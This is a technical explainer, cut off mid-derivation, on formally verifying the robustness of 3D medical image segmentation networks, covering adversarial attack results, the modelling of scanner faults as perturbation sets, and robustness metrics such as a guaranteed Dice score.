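# Formal verification of 3D medical image segmentation networks

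## 3D segmentation networks and what a formal guarantee is

Formal verification of a neural network is the attempt to prove mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a defined set, including inputs it has never been run on. The networks discussed here label medical scans, such as CT or MRI, which are 3D images made of small cells called voxels, each holding one intensity value per channel. A segmentation network assigns every voxel to a class, such as kidney or background, and the resulting volume of labels is called the mask. A clinician who relies on a mask has reason to ask whether it would have been much the same if the scan had been slightly noisier or darker. Testing on more scans answers this in part, while a proof answers it fully but only for the alterations it covers.

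### How a 3D U-Net turns a volume into a mask

Most systems that outline organs for radiotherapy are still built on the U-Net or its variants, according to the review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026). *3D U-Net* (Çiçek, Abdulkadir and colleagues, 2016) introduced the 3D form by replacing each 2D operation in an existing network for flat images with its 3D counterpart.

The basic operation is the convolution, in which a kernel of 3×3×3 weights, set during training, slides over the volume. At each position, the network multiplies each of the 27 voxels under the kernel by the corresponding weight, then sums the products and adds a constant. Equal weights blur the image, while weights that are positive on one side and negative on the other detect edges. Each layer applies many kernels, each producing one output channel, and every kernel in the next layer sums over all of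 these channels. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows each convolution, replacing negative values with zero and leaving other values unchanged.

The first half of the network shrinks the volume. After two convolutions, max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2×2×2 block, which halves the resolution in every direction. After three such halvings, each value in the resulting coarse grid summarises a wide region. The second half restores the resolution. An up-convolution uses learned weights to spread each coarse value over a 2×2×2 block, and two more convolutions refine the result. Pooling loses the exact position of boundaries, so skip connections copy the fine-grained values from the first half and attach them as extra channels to the layer of equal resolution in the second half.

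A final 1×1×1 convolution reduces the channels at each voxel to one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the voxel is assigned the class with the largest number. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a proof about the labels can compare the scores directly. With only two classes, a threshold is enough. The kidney network in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) labels a voxel as kidney when its value is above the threshold and as background when it is below.

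The network of Çiçek and colleagues has 19,069,955 parameters. It takes in a tile of 132×132×116 voxels and labels the central 44×44×28. These dimensions imply that each label depends on a block of input about 88 voxels on a side, or about 680,000 voxels, so a change well away from an organ's edge can alter the labels at that edge.

Convolution, up-convolution and the copying of channels are affine (weighted sums plus constants), so they are easy to apply to a whole set of inputs at once. ReLU and max pooling are not affine, and they cause most of the difficulty in verification. Stuart and Duggirala left pooling out of their network for simplicity. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, is affine as long as its mean and standard deviation stay fixed after training. Çiçek and colleagues recomputed both from each new scan because that worked best on their data, but doing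 so would add another nonlinear step to any proof.

### What the masks are for, and how to score them

Radiotherapy planners need outlines of the tumour and of the healthy organs that the beam should spare. Drawing these by hand is slow. The Society of Radiographers' *AI auto contouring in radiotherapy* cites a clinical comparison in which manual contouring took three hours and automatic contouring took six minutes. In *A prospective multicenter trial of deep learning auto-segmentation for organs at risk* (2026), 37 physicians contoured CT images of 500 patients from five centres, by hand and with AI assistance. Errors in such contours could leave healthy tissue inadequately protected, as Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025) note.

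Masks are also used to measure the volume of lesions and organs. Multiplying the number of voxels labelled as lesion by the volume of one voxel gives the lesion's volume, so 4,000 voxels of one cubic millimetre make 4 millilitres. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* reports that TotalSegmentator, a U-Net-based system that segments 104 structures in CT, processed 4,004 examinations, and the resulting measurements showed that the volume of the aorta increases with age.

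To measure accuracy, developers compare the network's mask with the ground truth, a mask that human experts have drawn or agreed. The usual measure is the Dice score. For a network mask P and a ground truth G, *MedFM-Robust* (2026), a benchmark of medical image models, gives the standard formula:

Dice = 2 |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

Suppose the experts mark 100 voxels as kidney, the network marks 90, and 80 voxels are in both masks. The Dice score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 90) = 0.84, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement. A related measure, intersection over union, divides the 80 shared voxels by the 110 that appear in either mask and gives 0.73, so scores from papers that use different measures cannot be compared directly. Neither measure depends on where the errors lie, so missing 20 voxels spread over the surface of a kidney lowers the score exactly as much as missing 20 in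 one lump beside the spinal cord.

### The gap that test accuracy leaves

TotalSegmentator's mean Dice score is 0.943. This is an average over the scans in a test set, and it supports a prediction about new scans of the same kind. It gives little information about how the network performs on slightly altered versions of any single scan. If each voxel in a small volume of 32×32×32 voxels can stay as it is or move one grey level up or down, the number of possible scans is 3 to the power 32,768, which has more than 15,000 digits. Few of them would look any different to the eye, and no test set can include more than a negligible fraction of them.

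An adversarial attack searches for a small alteration to the input that makes the output as wrong as possible. *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* (Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez, 2021) adapts a standard suite of attacks from image recognition to volumetric segmentation. *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation* (Hanif, Naseer and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack that alters the frequency content of a scan instead of its individual voxels.

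Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison from this early period in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*. They trained six networks from scratch, two of them convolutional (a U-Net and SegResNet), two based on transformers (UNETR and SwinUNETR) and two based on Mamba, a newer sequence model. The four datasets covered abdominal organs in CT (BTCV and AbdomenCT-1k), the heart in MRI (ACDC) and head and neck tumours in CT/PET (Hecktor), all at an input size of 96×96×96 voxels. In the main, "white-box" experiments, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses them to work out which way to change each voxel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) did this in a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) took 20 smaller steps. Neither could change any voxel by more than 8/255 of the intensity range. The frequency attack,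 VAFA, has its own limit. The study also added random Gaussian noise for comparison. The table gives the average change in Dice score, in points out of 100, over the six networks.

| Dataset | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 0.7 | 21.9 | 41.3 | 56.2 |
| ACDC | 1.3 | 28.2 | 61.5 | 33.0 |
| Hecktor | 2.3 | 26.8 | 38.9 | 26.7 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 1.3 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 58.7 |

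The U-Net scored 75.7 on clean BTCV scans. Random noise changed the score by 0.3 points, so someone testing only with random noise would have judged the network stable, but a PGD attack lowered the score by 43.7 points.

The paper's results rank the architectures' robustness less clearly than its abstract suggests. SegResNet has the largest average white-box loss, at 47.0 points, although the abstract names the Mamba-based networks as the most vulnerable. The two Mamba networks lost 43.8 and 42.4 points, about the same as the plain U-Net (42.5). UNETR lost the least, but its loss of 34.2 points is still far too large for clinical use.

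An attack can work without knowledge of the target network's weights. Malik and colleagues computed alterations on the U-Net and applied them to the other five networks on BTCV. PGD alterations lowered scores by at most 2.3 points, but VAFA alterations lowered them by 27 to 58 points. Transfer was much weaker on the tumour dataset, and the scores of SAM-Med3D, which was trained on far more data, fell less than those of the networks trained on single datasets.

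Later work has added successful attacks but no dependable defence. Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2025), in *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, report a frequency-domain attack that takes less computation and transfers better to unseen networks. Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, tested two attacks on a U-Net for ultrasound images without access to its weights. According to the journal version, simple image preprocessing recovered up to 36% of the Dice score lost to one attack, but no defence achieved a statistically significant recovery against the other, a frequency-domain attack.

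The attacks show that a network with a high test score can still make very large errors on scans that differ only slightly from the test scans. None of these figures measures how often a scanner would produce a harmful alteration by itself, because an attacker tunes the pattern to the network, unlike ordinary noise.

### What a proof would have to establish

A proof begins with one actual scan, the reference scan x₀, and the mask that the network gives for it, the reference mask. Around x₀ the verifier fixes a perturbation set X, the bounded set of altered scans that the proof is to cover. The most common choice is an L-infinity bound, under which each voxel i may change by at most ε, independently of the others:

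X = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every voxel i }

The limit of 8/255 in the experiments of Malik and colleagues has this form. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it produces the reference mask for every scan in X. Weaker versions allow some voxels to change. The property is local because it covers only one scan and those close to it, so the next patient's scan needs its own proof. Robustness also doesn't depend on the ground truth. A network that labels every voxel in every scan as background is robust at every scan but has no clinical use, so a proof of robustness can only supplement evidence of accuracy.

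X normally contains infinitely many scans, so the verifier cannot test them one by one. Set-based methods instead pass the whole set through the network layer by layer, commonly representing it as a star set. They aim to compute the reachable set, which contains every output the network can give for an input in X. If all those outputs are acceptable, the property holds.

Finding the reachable set exactly often takes too much computation, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly other points. For example, a voxel might be labeled kidney when its score is above 0.5, and its true score might range from 0.52 to 0.60 over all scans in X. If the tool computes a range of 0.51 to 0.66, the whole range is above the threshold, so the label is proved. If it computes 0.45 to 0.70, the range includes scores on both sides of the threshold,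 so the tool cannot determine whether the label changes, even though it never does. A tighter over-approximation might prove the label.

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. A correct method based on over-approximation is sound because it checks a set that contains every reachable output, including any bad ones. It is generally incomplete, however, so "unknown" is a normal verdict. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a verification toolbox, illustrates how much the tightness of the approximation matters. In a test on handwritten digits, with small errors in the network's weights instead of its inputs, the paper's method proved 69 of 100 classifications safe, while an older method proved 13. The remaining classifications were undecided, which does not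 mean they were unsafe.

The computation needed for completeness can grow quickly with the number of unstable ReLUs. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the set is affine there. A ReLU whose input can take either sign is unstable, and an exact method has to follow both cases. Twenty unstable ReLUs can produce up to about a million combinations, and each additional one can double the number.

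Segmentation makes all of this harder because the output is large. A classifier gives one label per image, while a segmentation network labels every voxel. Stuart and Duggirala point out that verifying a segmentation network on a volume of 32×32×32 voxels amounts to verifying 32,768 classifications, and strict robustness requires all of them to hold at once. A method that left one voxel in ten thousand undecided would still leave about three undecided in each volume, so it could not prove robustness. The 96×96×96 inputs in the attack experiments have 27 times as many voxels.

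### No attack found, no violation, few violations

Three claims about the robustness of a network on a single scan sound alike and are easily confused.

The value of a report that no attack was found depends on how good the search was. On BTCV, with the same limit on each voxel, FGSM lowered SegResNet's score by 20.9 points and PGD lowered it by 60.7, so testing with FGSM alone would have underestimated the damage by a factor of three. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports the same problem with ordinary photographs. Networks trained with 50% attacked images, a standard defence, were essentially as vulnerable as undefended ones, and changes of less than one colour level were enough to defeat them. No single attack was always best. One did better where small changes sufficed, and others did better where larger changes were necessary. Whenever a search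 fails, then, another method might still have succeeded.

"No violation exists" is a claim about every scan in X, so only a sound proof can establish it. Once proved, it holds even against attacks within X that have not been invented yet. An attack can refute it by finding a single counterexample in X, so it is sensible to run a quick attack before starting a computationally intensive proof.

The claim that violations are rare only has meaning relative to a probability distribution over the altered scans. If a tester draws 3,000 altered scans at random from that distribution and the mask stays within its limits every time, the tester can state with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand scans from the distribution violate the limits. This requires 3,000 runs of the network, whatever its architecture, and for large networks a probabilistic guarantee of this general kind may be the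 only feasible one. But X may still contain a scan on which the network fails disastrously. In the experiments of Malik and colleagues, the networks barely changed their output under random noise but lost tens of points to alterations that random sampling would almost never have drawn.

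## Choosing the set of perturbed scans

A proof covers only the scans in the perturbation set X, so its clinical value depends on how well X matches the faults that real scanners produce. Set-based verifiers need X in a particular form. In the definition of Tumlin and colleagues, a star set consists of an anchor c, which is usually the reference scan, some generators v₁ to vₘ, which are volumes of the same shape as the scan, and linear constraints on the weights α:

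X = { c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q }

The generators set the patterns in which the scan may change, and the linear inequalities, one per row of Pα ≤ q, limit how strong each change may be. To turn an imaging fault into such a set, one writes down the formula for the fault and gives each unknown quantity in it a generator.

### One free variable per voxel

The L-infinity box has one generator for every voxel. Generator vᵢ is 1 at voxel i and 0 elsewhere, and its weight lies between −ε and ε. A scan of 32×32×32 voxels has 32,768 generators, which take up more than a billion numbers if the tool stores them in full. But the box is easy to specify, because the user only has to supply the lowest and highest value of each voxel. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the NNV toolbox, computes these bounds for a volume by subtracting and adding 0.01 at every voxel, then clipping both results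 to [0, 1].

The box, which lets each voxel's intensity change independently by up to ε, requires no knowledge of the scanner and suits a threat model in which an attacker can alter individual voxels. It is a poor model of imaging faults. It includes harmful patterns that ordinary noise almost never produces, and it often leaves out the effects of miscalibration and uneven magnetic fields, which can shift whole regions together by more than any ε for which a proof is feasible.

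### Faults with few free variables

The simplest correlated fault is a global brightness shift, in which every voxel changes by the same unknown amount β:

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ + β, with −b ≤ β ≤ b

This set has a single generator, a volume filled with ones. If the software clips intensities to [0, 1], the formula needs a small correction for voxels with intensities near either end of that range. Clipping equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so a verifier can handle it as one more layer even though it is not affine.

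Beam hardening is a fault of CT. An X-ray beam contains photons of many energies, and the body absorbs the low-energy ones more readily. Rays through the thick middle of the body lose more of them, and the middle of the reconstructed image comes out too dark, an effect known as cupping. Stuart and Duggirala model it as

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ − δgᵢ, with δ_min ≤ δ ≤ δ_max

where g is 1 at the centre of the image and falls evenly to 0 at the edges. However large the volume is, one generator is enough. The price is that g has a fixed shape, so the proof does not cover the less regular dark bands that bone or metal can cause.

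In MRI, uneven sensitivity of the receiver coils makes brightness drift smoothly across the image. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, describe this bias field with polynomials, one that multiplies the image and one that is added to it. Extended from two dimensions to three, their formula is

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ · Σ aᵣₛₜ uʳvˢwᵗ + Σ dᵣₛₜ uʳvˢwᵗ

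where u, v and w give the position of voxel i on a scale from 0 to 1 and each exponent runs from 0 to the order k. The unknowns are the coefficients a and d. Although the first polynomial multiplies the scan, the scan itself is fixed, so the result is linear in the coefficients and a star set represents it exactly. At order zero only two unknowns remain, a contrast factor and a brightness shift. A third-order field has 16 coefficients of each kind in two dimensions and would have 64 of each kind in three.

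A gamma change brightens or darkens the middle greys and leaves black and white as they are:

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ^γ, with γ_min ≤ γ ≤ γ_max

Gamma changes also have one unknown, but it is the exponent γ, so the altered scans lie along a curve and no star set with one generator matches them exactly. For γ between 0.9 and 1.1, a voxel can change by about 10 grey levels out of 255, and the straight-line approximation x₀ᵢ + (γ − 1) x₀ᵢ ln x₀ᵢ is off by less than one. A set with one generator for γ and an error term of up to one grey level for each voxel therefore contains every scan altered by a γ in this range. The set again needs a variable for each voxel, but with about a tenth of the range that a plain box would need.

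The last construction confines the change to a patch. Voxels outside the patch keep their values, and each voxel inside may take any value between l and u:

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ outside the patch, l ≤ xᵢ ≤ u inside it

An n×n×n patch needs n³ generators if its voxels vary independently. Stuart and Duggirala describe their patch as n×n×n, but for n = 3 they list only 3 initial generators instead of 27. Either some voxels in the patch share a variable or the patch is smaller than described, and these two cases lead to different certificates.

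### What is lost by boxing a correlated fault

VeriVITAL represents both the bias field and the gamma change as boxes. For the bias field, the tutorial's code multiplies each voxel by the lowest and highest values the field may take there. For gamma, it raises each voxel to the powers γ_max and γ_min. For each, it passes the two resulting images to the verifier as lower and upper bounds. This takes a line or two of code, and practically any tool accepts the resulting set, but the set ignores how voxels change together.

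Suppose the field lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and two neighbouring voxels both have the value 0.5. A smooth field scales them almost equally, perhaps to 0.47 each. The box also allows 0.45 next to 0.55, which is a false edge in uniform tissue, and segmentation networks rely on edges to find organ boundaries.

A proof over the box also holds for the real fault, because the box contains every scan that the fault can produce. A counterexample from the box may not apply to the real fault, since it may be an image that no scanner could make. The tutorial recommends running the network on the two bounding images first and reporting "not robust" if either changes the class. This shortcut is valid for gamma, because the fault can produce both images, but it may report a false failure when bias-field bounds vary from voxel to voxel, because the fault may not be able to produce those images.

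The proof over the box is also harder to obtain because letting voxels change independently can widen the range of a convolution's output, which makes more ReLUs unstable in the next step. If every voxel under a kernel shifts by β, the output changes by β times the sum of the weights. If each voxel moves independently by up to ε, the output can change by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, a brightness shift doesn't change the output of an edge-detecting kernel with nine weights of 1, nine of −1 and nine of 0, but a box of radius ε lets that output vary by 18ε in either direction.

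Describing the fault with few variables helps only if the verifier keeps track of them. Interval bound propagation, a fast method, records only the lowest and highest values for each unit. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that it gives the same output bounds for a brightness shift of up to b as for the full box of radius b. In both cases, voxel i starts with the interval from x₀ᵢ − b to x₀ᵢ + b, so the rest of the computation is identical. Star sets keep the shared variable, as do symbolic intervals, which express each bound as a linear function of the inputs. Henriksen and Lomuscio also trained networks against bias fields, and certified robustness was up to 31% higher with symbolic intervals than with plain ones.

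Having few variables also makes it practical to split the problem. If a verifier fails on brightness shifts from −0.05 to 0.05, it can split the range into ten pieces and try each one. Ten successful proofs cover the whole range. Splitting the range of each of 32,768 independent voxels in half would produce 2 to the power 32,768 pieces. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) combines this kind of splitting with symbolic intervals and reports analysing classifiers with up to 11 million parameters, on datasets that include MRI scans.

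### Independent noise compared with a brightness shift

*Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, a self-published manuscript by DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam, directly compares the L-infinity box with the brightness shift. Their networks are small classifiers of 2D images of 28×28 pixels, so the results are only indirectly relevant to the segmentation of volumes. The images are chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and photographs of skin lesions (DermaMNIST). For each dataset, they trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional one. For each combination of network and perturbation set, they took 20 test images that the network classified correctly. Two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, each attempted the resulting 320 problems.

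The brightness shift produced more counterexamples and more undecided cases than the L-infinity box. For the convolutional network on chest X-rays, the verifiers returned 23 counterexamples in 80 runs under the brightness shift and one in 80 under the box. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that brightness shifts expose more severe failures than independent noise.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion as worded, because the two kinds of set mostly differed in size. The shifts went up to 5 or 10 grey levels out of 255, and the boxes up to 1, 3 or 5. Every shift of at most 5 levels lies inside the box of radius 5, so at equal radii the box contains every failure that the shift does, and usually others. The results do show that a network can be provably robust to small independent changes and still fail under a larger change in brightness, so a certificate for a small box can't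 replace one for brightness shifts.

The two verifiers never contradicted each other. Marabou left 71 of the 320 problems undecided within its 120-second limit, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of those, 62 by finding a counterexample. The totals are less reliable, because the text gives 416 robust verdicts, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknowns over the 640 runs, while the manuscript's chart comparing the verifiers implies 406, 160 and 74.

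### What the VNN-LIB format can express

Many verifiers read their problems in a common format, VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes one file that holds the trained network in the exchange format ONNX and another that holds the property as constraints on the network's input and output variables. An L-infinity box needs two inequalities per voxel.

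Stuart and Duggirala argue that VNN-LIB cannot represent beam hardening, because the changes at different voxels have to depend on a common variable. (Their sentence has "beam forming", evidently a slip.) It is true that the format offers no way to declare a free variable such as δ. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the grammar of the new version, in which a query can declare only the inputs, outputs and hidden values of networks. The same grammar, however, permits arithmetic between inputs, and this makes it possible to eliminate δ. If voxel c lies at the centre, where g is 1, then δ equals x₀c − x_c, and every other voxel satisfies

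xᵢ − x₀ᵢ = gᵢ (x_c − x₀c)

These equations, with lower and upper bounds on x_c, describe the beam-hardening set exactly. Version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0, so the practical obstacle is what the tools accept. According to Roy and colleagues, version 1.0 had no formal syntax and tools implemented incompatible variants of it. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam note that most verification pipelines assume independent bounds on each input.

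An older way around the restriction is to build the fault into the network. The user adds a layer in front that takes the unknown coefficients as input and outputs the altered scan. A plain box over the coefficients then describes the whole fault. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) included a benchmark of this kind, with bias fields on small colour photographs. Its networks had 16 inputs, one for each coefficient, with ε = 0.06 and a limit of five minutes per problem. Beam hardening would need a single input, δ.

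Since the weights of the added fault layer contain the reference scan, every scan needs its own network file, and the tool verifies a different file from the one the hospital runs. Roy and colleagues make the same complaint about merging networks before verification. Their version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, so a user could declare the fault layer as a separate network and require its output to equal the input of the unmodified segmentation network.

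A verifier may support only part of the new language, so *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced named subsets of it. Users can also search VNN-LIB's solver database for tools by the arithmetic and network operations they support. 3D networks face barriers besides the format. Stuart and Duggirala could not get α,β-CROWN to run on their U-Net, and the verifier's developers confirmed that they had not tested it on 3D inputs. Stuart and Duggirala wrote their own verifier, which takes the anchor, generators and constraints directly.

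### Checking the set before relying on a proof

A verifier will accept a badly constructed set without complaint, and the "darkening" set of Stuart and Duggirala shows how easily this can happen. According to their text, every voxel brighter than a threshold T has its intensity reduced by a factor between 0 and ε, where ε is 0.005, 0.01 or 0.015. A natural formula for this is

xᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) x₀ᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ ε, wherever x₀ᵢ > T

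With ε = 0.005, a voxel of intensity 200 could then take any value from 199 to 200. The paper's worked example instead limits it to values from 0 to 1 (0.005 × 200). The construction matches the example, because the anchor is the reference scan with the bright voxels set to 0, and each generator adds back at most ε times the original intensity. Read literally, the set contains only scans whose brightest voxels are almost black, so it excludes the reference scan.

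This might be a mistake only in the text, but the reported results suggest otherwise. For most darkening runs, the paper lists voxels that are provably misclassified in every scan in the set. The paper's definition of a fragile voxel implies that "misclassified" means labeled differently from the reference mask. If so, a set that includes the reference scan cannot have such a voxel, because the network gives every voxel in that scan its reference label.

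If the anchor is the reference scan, setting all weights to zero must satisfy the constraints for the set to include that scan. The beam-hardening set also fails this test in the runs that finished. In those runs, the decrease at the centre ranged from 50 to 51 grey levels in a single layer of the volume, so a proof would cover scans with a severe fault of almost fixed strength, but not milder ones. A set that excludes the reference scan can be appropriate for studying what happens once a fault has occurred, but the certificate should then be labelled as applying only to scans with that fault. A claim of robustness to beam hardening of up to 51 grey levels requires a range that starts at 0. It also helps to look at a few scans drawn at random from the set, which would have revealed the black voxels at once.

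The ranges should come from measurements. Physicists regularly scan phantoms, which are objects of known composition. The spread of the readings over weeks and across machines gives a defensible limit for a brightness shift, and the difference between the centre and the edge of a uniform water phantom gives one for cupping. Neither Stuart and Duggirala nor DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam cite such measurements for their ranges. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a certificate covers ordinary variation or only a small part of it.

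Finally, the limits have to apply at the right stage of processing. CT intensities are in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1000 and water is 0. If the software maps the range from −200 to 300 onto the interval from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 at the network's input means 5 Hounsfield units. If it maps the range from −1000 to 1000 instead, the same change means 20. MRI software often subtracts the mean of each scan and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels any global brightness shift, so a proof for such shifts added after normalisation covers a fault that cannot reach the network.

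Resampling also changes what the limits mean. Stuart and Duggirala reduced their volumes from 128 to 32 voxels along each side, so a one-voxel patch in the smaller volume corresponds to a 4×4×4 block in the original scan. If the software averages the 64 values in each block, independent noise shrinks by a factor of eight, while a brightness shift is unchanged. A noise limit measured on the original scan would then be far too large at the network's input, and the verifier would have to prove robustness to more noise than the scanner produces.

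## Stating what must hold of the output mask

A segmentation mask labels each voxel separately, and strict robustness, which requires every label to stay the same, is too demanding to be useful. Some voxels along the surface of an organ have scores close to the threshold even in the reference scan, so a very slight alteration can change the label of one of them. A radiotherapy planner would not care about one such voxel but would care about a missing lobe of the liver. Whoever commissions a proof therefore has to decide how much of the mask may change and which changes matter.

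Most early verifiers could not handle such a property directly. *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham et al., 2019) notes that earlier work focused on properties that are linear in the network's output, such as one class scoring higher than another. The paper extends verification to some nonlinear properties, but the overlap between two masks is difficult to handle because a voxel's score affects it only by crossing the threshold. Verifiers usually prove a simple property of each voxel instead, then count the voxels for which the proof succeeds.

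### Three verdicts for each voxel

With two classes, a verifier can prove a voxel's label only if the computed range of its score lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Comparing the proved labels with the reference mask, as Stuart and Duggirala do, gives each voxel one of three verdicts:

- **Certainly unchanged:** the voxel has its reference label in every scan in X.
- **Certainly changed:** the voxel has a different label in every scan in X.
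- **Undecided:** the verifier has proved neither.

No voxel can be certainly changed if X includes the reference scan, so a proof of ordinary robustness uses only the other two verdicts.

With several classes, each voxel has one interval of scores per class. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) pick the class with the highest lower bound. If that bound exceeds the upper bounds of all other classes, the voxel gets that label in every scan. Otherwise it is undecided. This test is safe but ignores how the scores vary together. For example, if the kidney score ranges from 2.0 to 3.0 and the background score from 1.5 to 2.5, the intervals overlap and the voxel is undecided, even if the kidney score is always 0.5 higher. A verifier that bounds the difference between the scores can decide such voxels.

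The literature uses "unknown" for undecided voxels in two senses. Hashemi and colleagues define a voxel as unknown when some perturbations change its label and others do not. Pal, Lee and Johnson (2023), in *Benchmark*, use the term when the verifier can give no guarantee. The first sense describes the network and the second describes the proof. A verifier's list of undecided voxels can contain some whose labels really change and others whose range it overestimated. Running the network on a few scans from X may expose some of the voxels whose labels change.

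### Percentages, and what to divide by

Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, introduced robustness verification for segmentation and proposed several measures. Pal and colleagues restate three of them with formulas. The robustness value is the share of the whole image that is certainly unchanged:

RV = 100% × unchanged voxels / all voxels

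Robustness sensitivity is the average number of output labels in doubt for each input voxel that the perturbation alters:

RS = (changed + undecided voxels) / altered input voxels

Sensitivity here means the number of labels put in doubt per perturbed voxel. It is unrelated to clinical sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test finds. It is a poor measure of severity, because a perturbation of one voxel that puts 10 labels in doubt has a sensitivity of 10, while a perturbation of 1,000 voxels that puts 500 in doubt has a sensitivity of 0.5. When Pal and colleagues altered one to five pixels in images of handwritten digits, the robustness value fell steadily as the number of altered pixels rose, but sensitivity showed no steady trend.

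Robust IoU, the third measure, computes the intersection over union for each class between the verified mask and a fixed mask, then averages over the classes. Pal and colleagues illustrate all three measures on an image of 4×4 pixels, of which three belong to the digit 1 and 13 to the background. Darkening two pixels by one grey level makes the network label two background pixels as 7. The robustness value is 14/16, or 0.875, and the sensitivity is 2/2, or 1. The paper gives the robust IoU as 0.6154. This figure requires averaging over three classes: 11/13 for the background, 1 for the digit 1, and 0 for the digit 7, which is absent from the original mask. Averaging over only the two original classes gives 0.923. The required minimum in the example is 0.8, so whether the network passes depends on which classes are included in the average, and the formula does not specify this. For medical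 masks, stating the requirement separately for each organ is safer.

The robustness value has a more serious fault for medical use, because most of a scan is background. One of the kidneys in Stuart and Duggirala's tests occupies fewer than 80 of the 32,768 voxels. If all the kidney's voxels were undecided and all the background were certified, the robustness value would still be above 99.7%, even though the proof would not rule out an output mask with no kidney. The same problem appears in street scenes. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that 81.8% of pixels stay correct under one size of perturbation, but its guaranteed IoU for the small "person" class is only 3.8%, compared with 47.4% without perturbation.

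Stuart and Duggirala therefore divide by the size of the organ. They define a voxel as fragile if at least one scan in X gives it a label other than its reference label, and

fragility = fragile voxels / organ voxels in the reference mask

An over-approximation can only bound the number of fragile voxels. The voxels that certainly change give a lower bound, and adding the undecided ones gives an upper bound. A guarantee should use the upper bound, which f denotes from here on. If X includes the reference scan, the lower bound is zero, but the tester can raise it by running an attack and counting the voxels that change.

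Fragility can exceed 1, because background voxels near the organ count in the numerator but not in the denominator. It also depends strongly on the organ's size in voxels. If the verifier cannot decide one layer of voxels on each side of the surface of a 10×10×10-voxel cube, 488 voxels inside and 728 outside are undecided, so f is about 1.2. For a 100×100×100-voxel cube with the same two undecided layers, f is 0.12. Fragilities therefore can't be compared directly between a coarse grid and a full-resolution scan, or between an adrenal gland and a liver.

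### A guaranteed Dice score

Clinicians and developers are used to Dice scores, and the voxel verdicts are enough to derive a guaranteed one. Let F be the set of voxels certified as organ in every scan in X, U the undecided voxels, and G the ground truth. Every remaining voxel is certified background. For any scan in X, the network's mask P then consists of all of F and some part V of U, which gives

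Dice = 2 (|F ∩ G| + |V ∩ G|) / (|F| + |V| + |G|)

The worst case is the choice of V that makes this fraction smallest. Adding an undecided voxel that lies outside G increases the denominator by 1 and leaves the numerator alone, so the score falls. Adding one that lies inside G increases the numerator by 2 and the denominator by 1. As the fraction is never above 1, this raises the score or leaves it at 1. In the worst case, then, the mask includes every undecided voxel outside G and none inside it:

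Dice ≥ 2 |F ∩ G| / (|F| + |U \ G| + |G|)

where U \ G means the undecided voxels outside the ground truth. The opposite choice, V = U ∩ G, gives the highest possible score. With several organs, the same formula applies to each in turn. For the liver, F contains the voxels certified as liver, and U contains those for which liver is possible but not certain. A voxel that could be spleen or kidney but never liver counts as certified background here, even though its own label is undecided.

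As an example, take an organ of 1,000 voxels in the ground truth and the following verdicts.

| Verdict | Inside ground truth | Outside ground truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified organ (F) | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Undecided (U) | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Certified background | 50 | all others | |

The guaranteed Dice score is 2 × 860 / (900 + 60 + 1,000) = 0.878, and the best possible score is 2 × 950 / (900 + 90 + 1,000) = 0.955. If the reference mask contains the 900 certified voxels and 100 of the undecided ones, 80 of which lie inside the ground truth, its score is 2 × 940 / 2,000 = 0.94. The perturbations in X can therefore lower the score by at most about 0.06. Massena and colleagues derive the corresponding worst case for intersection over union in 2D images, which here would be 860 / (1,000 + 40 + 60) = 0.78.

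A certificate for a new patient has no ground truth to refer to, but the same reasoning works against the reference mask R. Let R contain n voxels. Suppose an altered scan removes a of them from the mask and adds b others, where a + b is at most fn. The Dice score between the two masks is

2 (n − a) / (2n − a + b)

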